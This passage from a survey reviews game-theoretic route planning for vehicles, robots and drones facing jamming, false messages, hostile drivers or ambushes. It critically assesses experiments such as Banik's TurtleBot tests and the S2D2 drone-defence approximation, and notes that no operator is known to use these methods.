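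Much interference does not come from an opponent who adapts to the planner's routes. sUAS News' *Civil Aviation Authority issues guidance as counter-drone technology disrupts UK airspace* (2026) reports that Britain's Civil Aviation Authority has issued guidance after a "dramatic increase" in radio jamming by the military and the police, mainly in response to drones. Iowa Public Radio's *How GPS jamming and drones are creating new threats for civilian aviation* (2026) describes a medevac plane that crashed into mountains in New Mexico at night after a military jamming exercise had knocked out its GPS. Because an exercise does not move to intercept a particular vehicle, a planner can treat it as a hazard in a known place and take the best single route around it. Mixing routes helps only against someone who adapts to the planner's habits.

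The same interference also affects some vehicles more than others. *Defending a City from Multi-Drone Attacks* (Mutzari, Deb and colleagues, 2025) points out that jamming GPS does not stop a drone that navigates by camera or radar, and that jamming the radio link does not stop a drone that flies itself. The success probability on an edge therefore depends on the vehicle as well as the place, so two drones on the same map may need different mixes of routes.

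### False obstacles and a false trailer

None of these cases involves a driverless car. Banik's evidence on false messages between cars comes from the TurtleBot3 Burger, a small wheeled research robot, which he used both as hardware and in the robot simulator Gazebo.

Other vehicles send the robot messages about obstacles beyond the range of its sensors, and the attacker sends false messages. At each stage, the robot can trust the messages or ask roadside equipment to check them. It slows down while it waits for a check. Every cost in the game is the time taken by a normal stage, a stage with a check, or a stage in which a false message misleads the robot. The model uses the version of the game in which the defender does not see attacks unless she checks for them.

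In the first test, the simulated robot crosses an open floor, and false obstacles push it off its planned line. In one run, the robot was off its line at 5.2 seconds. After a check exposed the attack, it was returning to the line by 7.9 seconds, and it arrived at 23 seconds. The average travel time closely matched the value of the game.

The second test takes place in a traffic lane where overtaking is impossible. The attacker inserts a large false vehicle, such as a trailer, in front of the robot, which slows down behind it. Banik ran this test in simulation and on the real robot. The simulated average again matched the game's value closely, while the real robot was slightly faster than predicted. He attributes the difference to stage costs that were not really constant, noisy motion, and the robot keeping its precomputed policy after slowing down instead of solving the game again. He reports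 only "multiple" runs, but the axes of his charts suggest about 20 on the open floor and between 40 and 50 in the lane.

The agreement is good, but it shows only that a few numbers describe the robot's delays well. The defender's equilibrium schedule makes every plan of attack equally costly to her, so if the costs are right, her average time should equal the value whether the attacker follows his own best mix, attacks at every stage or never attacks. The agreement doesn't show that the attacker in the model behaves like a real one, or that another schedule for the checks would have done worse. Runs with a different schedule could have tested the second point, but Banik reports none.

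### A car that may be hostile

Banik also tested the game with a stranger who may turn hostile. In the first experiment, one TurtleBot follows another. The leader may brake to delay the follower, and the follower may brake first to keep a safe distance. A stage takes the follower 1 unit of time at normal speed, 1.18 if it brakes, and 1.38 if the leader brakes to delay it while it is at normal speed. The journey has 25 stages, and the leader has a 25% chance of turning hostile in each.

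If travel after a detection still counts, Banik's formulas give an expected journey of about 26.5 units, compared with 25 without any threat and 29.5 for a follower that brakes at every stage. In 50 runs with real robots, he found that the measured times differed from the predicted ones by an amount he doesn't state. He attributes the difference to poor synchronisation, delays and errors in the robots' positions. Even a small difference could matter, because the threat accounts for only 1.5 of the 26.5 units. A 3% error in the total would be about half of the 1.5 units that the game is meant to explain.

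The follower braked more and more often as the journey went on, then stopped braking near the end. This fits the theory, in which a follower facing a 25% chance of hostility per stage should never brake in the last three stages, where little remains to protect. But the robots drew their actions from the computed policy, so their behaviour shows only that they could carry it out, and Banik still found a constant gap between the planned and observed frequencies.

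In the more realistic lane-change experiment, one robot drives straight ahead while another merges into its lane, and each can follow its predicted path or slow down. The cost of a stage now depends on how close the two robots come. The straight-driving robot solves a game of 30 stages, acts only on the first, and solves a new game half a second later. Banik set the chance of hostility to 10% arbitrarily and also tested a robot that was certainly hostile.

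Banik averaged 50 runs at each of two normal speeds, 0.15 and 0.18 metres per second, and compared them with simulations. Braking frequencies followed the simulated pattern about two seconds late, mostly because the robots were slow to synchronise their commands at the start. When the other robot was certain to be hostile, the defender drove more defensively and travelled a shorter distance in the same time. Banik compares paths and policies, but does not compare measured cost with predicted value.

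| Test | Runs | Measured against predicted cost |
|---|---|---|
| False obstacles, simulation | "Multiple" | Close match |
| False trailer, simulation | "Multiple" | Close match |
| False trailer, real robot | "Multiple" | Slightly faster than predicted |
| Following a car, real robots | 50 | Some difference, size not stated |
| Lane change, real robots | 50 per speed | Not compared |

During a two-second delay, these robots move about 30 centimetres, while a car at 50 km/h covers 28 metres. The laboratory tests also avoided some of the difficulties of a real road. In the car-following test, a motion-capture system located the robots. In the trailer test, Banik assumed that the roadside equipment always had correct information.

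His simulations of the lane change give another reason for caution. When he shortened the time between decisions, the randomness disappeared, and the defender always drove slowly while the other car always drove normally. Whether the best policy was mixed therefore depended on how often a vehicle makes a decision, which is an engineering choice.

### Several drones over a city

Robot tests involve one vehicle and one attacker. The city game of Mutzari and colleagues is much larger, with the attacker's drones flying to targets and the defender's drones trying to catch them, but it exists only on a computer.

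The targets are vertices, each with a value for the attacker and a loss for the defender. In each time step of the raid, drones on both sides can move to a neighbouring vertex or hover. An attacking drone has a battery, which limits its steps, and a payload, which limits its strikes. It is destroyed if it meets a defending drone at a vertex. The defender learns an attacking drone's location after its first strike, but the attackers never see the defenders. This is a Stackelberg game with the defender as leader.

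Computing the exact solution is NP-hard, so Mutzari and colleagues use an approximation called S2D2. It divides the city into neighbourhoods and solves a small game in each, with one attacking drone and one possible defending drone, for several probabilities that the defender is there. The results feed into an outer game that assigns drones to neighbourhoods, much as edge-games feed into the route-level game of Banik and Bopardikar.

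Mutzari and colleagues tested S2D2 on 80 real cities with between about 2,200 and 277,000 vertices, usually with four drones on each side, six units of battery and four strikes per drone. They compared it, against the same strong attacker, with a greedy rule that sends each defending drone after the nearest attacker it has seen. With randomly generated target values, S2D2 cut the defender's expected loss by a factor of 2.84 on average. S2D2 took about 15 times as long to run, up to 3.5 hours for the largest city.

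Another test used more realistic values for six cities, based on ratings by seven senior security officials. Government leadership buildings, security installations and power plants scored 5 out of 5, while tourist sites and sports arenas scored 3. S2D2 did better than the greedy rule in five cities, and its average advantage was 34%. It did worse in the sixth because it had calculated each neighbourhood's game for only three probabilities. When it used ten, it did better in all six cities.

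When the defender's estimates of the attacker's values were off by 10%, S2D2 won in all six cities and its average advantage rose to 41%. Worse information should not help the defender, so the rise probably comes from noise or the coarse approximation.

The formal guarantee is much weaker than these results. One of its conditions is that a single defending drone almost eliminates the damage in its neighbourhood. With the standard settings, which produce 32 neighbourhoods, the attacker's gain in a defended neighbourhood would have to be below 0.15% of the gain in an undefended one. In the paper's small example, a defender only halves the gain. Mutzari and colleagues acknowledge that real cities may not meet the conditions, and for those cities they rely on the experiments.

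The tests also cover only drones whose range is far too short to cross a whole city. The graphs come from street maps, so six steps take a drone only a few blocks. On a city graph with 28,671 vertices, S2D2 needed about 16 minutes for batteries of up to seven steps and 66 minutes for eight, and the time grows exponentially with the number of steps.

### When the road data are false

All these defences assume that the graph is accurate. An opponent who can change the data may not need to guess the vehicle's route. Suppose the defender has the two bridges from the checkpoint game, with detection probabilities of 0.5 and 0.25, and chooses between them at random so that her risk is 1/6. A false report that the second bridge is closed sends her over the first every time, so an attacker who waits there catches her half the time.

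In *Defense Against Shortest Path Attacks*, by Miller, Shafi and colleagues, an attacker removes edges until his chosen route becomes the shortest. The defender publishes a map with slightly altered distances. For example, the usual road between two towns may take 18 minutes, the attacker's chosen road 20, and two others 21 and 22. The attacker needs to remove only the usual road. If the published map lists the attacker's road at 23 minutes, drivers would turn to the other two first, so he has to remove three roads. Nobody loses time while the usual road is open, but if the attacker can still remove all three, he causes more disruption than before.

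Miller and colleagues count three costs: the distance people travel, the gap between the published and actual lengths, and the harm from a successful attack. They prove that finding the lowest-cost map with the lowest possible chance of attack is NP-hard. Their quick method repeatedly lengthens the edge that most reduces the chance of attack. In most tests, the chance of attack fell below one in a million, and users' costs rose by less than 5% in over 87% of cases.

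The tests used artificial networks and four real ones, covering US airports, UK metro stops, contacts at a conference and the internet. None was a road network. The method also needs alternative routes to send people along. The metro map has few, so travellers could hardly avoid the altered edges, and after about 100 changes the errors in the published times became a serious drawback. A road network with only a few bridges might behave the same way. The defender also needs a list of routes the attacker may want and a good estimate of the attacker's budget.

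This defence is for someone who publishes a map for many users, such as a navigation company. A convoy planner can more simply check a reported closure with a second source before changing her mix of routes.

### What a planner has to estimate

| Model | Estimates needed |
|---|---|
| Static attack | Success probability and loss at each place, plus travel times |
| Edge-game | Cost per stage of travelling, of checking and of an undetected attack; number of stages in the attacker's reach; how often a check fails |
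| Possibly hostile stranger | All of these, plus the chance of turning hostile in each stage |
| Route-level game | Edge costs and how many places the attacker can strike |
| Published-map defence | The attacker's likely target routes and budget |

An equipment trial could supply some of the model's inputs. A test like Jammertest can show how a receiver responds to false signals, and a planner can time a check. The chance of a successful attack at a given hill or bridge is harder to estimate because such attacks are rare.

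A wrong estimate of the delay an attack adds doesn't always lead to a worse plan. In the first example of two roads, tossing a coin is the best plan for any added delay above 10 minutes, so a planner who guesses 15 or 150 instead of the true 40 still chooses correctly. But if she guesses 8, she always takes the short road and can expect a trip of 60 minutes instead of 45. Overestimating does less harm in this example. If an attack really adds 8 minutes and she guesses 40, she tosses a coin and averages 29 minutes instead of 28.

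In the edge-game, some estimates matter for the choice of route and others for the checks. The table again uses the three-vertex map, with its direct edge and two-leg route, and the same stage costs (70 for a stage with an undetected attack). It gives the cost that the threat adds when the planner's estimates are wrong and the attacker knows the true values. This cost includes ordinary travel after a detection.

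| Truth | What she believes | Her chance of going direct | Best chance of going direct | Her added cost | Lowest possible added cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An undetected attack costs 70 | 70 | 38% | 38% | 29.6 | 29.6 |
| It costs 70 | 130 | 36% | 38% | 33.3 | 29.6 |
| It costs 130 | 70 | 38% | 36% | 51.6 | 33.3 |
| It costs 70, but a check misses one attack in five | 70, and checks never miss | 38% | 39% | 42.2 | 37.7 |

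Her mix of routes is nearly right in every row, because on this map the best probability of going direct stays between 33% and about 40% whatever the stage costs are, as long as a check costs less than an undetected attack. The wrong estimates harm her on the edge itself, because they make her check too rarely or too often. In the third row, the wrong mix of routes would add only 1.2 if her checks were right.

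The number of stages affects the route more than the exact damage does. If the attacker can reach only half of the direct edge, that edge is no more dangerous than one leg of the other route, and the best plan is to go direct half the time, with an added cost of 23.8. A planner who believes the whole edge is exposed goes direct 38% of the time, with an added cost of 29.6, even if she checks correctly once she is on the edge. When choosing a route, she should therefore put more effort into finding out how far a jammer reaches than into estimating the damage precisely.

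In both examples, overestimating the damage is safer than underestimating it. If every true loss is at most as high as the one in her table, her expected loss cannot exceed the value she calculated. Mutzari and colleagues assume for a similar reason that their attacker knows the defender's strategy: a defence against an overrated attacker may be wasteful, but the damage stays within what the model predicts. Overestimating also has a drawback, because a planner who worries only about ambushes may get very long trips, like those from the random mix in Boidot and Feron's comparison.

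The route-level game counts the cost of the defender's checks only on the edge where the attacker is waiting, so it assumes that she can tell on entering an edge whether he is there. This assumption affects the whole game, but an estimate of how well it holds is missing. A strong jamming signal might reveal the attacker, but a convincing false message would not. If she cannot tell, she must also run checks on empty edges or skip some checks, and the true cost is higher than in the table.

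### Use in service

Cash transport is close to the problem these games describe because a van serves the same banks repeatedly. Duykcaerts, Swartz and colleagues (2009), in *Ambush Avoidance in Vehicle Routing*, plan trips for an unescorted armoured van. The depot and the banks are safe, and a robber prepares one ambush at an intersection. His expected gain is the chance that the van passes, times the chance that the ambush succeeds, times the money on board. The planner draws the order of the banks at random, favouring safer orders, and then uses the flow program to find a mix of streets for each leg.

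They tried this on Joseph's map of Cambridge, with between three and six banks. A van can visit six banks in 720 orders, but the calculations took at most two minutes on a laptop. Their program adds up the van's chances of passing an intersection on each leg, which overstates the risk where legs overlap. If a van passes an intersection with probability 1/2 on each of two independent legs, it passes it at least once with probability 3/4, but the program counts 1. Duykcaerts and colleagues note that correcting this makes the problem nonlinear.

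They say the approach can be applied to the real world and call their results preliminary, but they do not mention a carrier that uses it. The other route-planning studies also name no drone service, robotaxi company, convoy operator or cash carrier that chooses its routes with such a game. Banik's robots drove in a laboratory, and the delivery drones of Sanjab and colleagues flew only in simulations. Černý and colleagues also simulated their military supply runs, although the US Office of Naval Research took part in developing the model.

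Security games have a better record in practice when the defender guards targets. Mutzari and colleagues refer to surveys of such games already in successful use, but the defender in them does not have to get a vehicle to a destination.

The lack of published examples is only weak evidence that no operator uses these methods, because companies that move cash or weapons have little reason to describe how they plan their trips.
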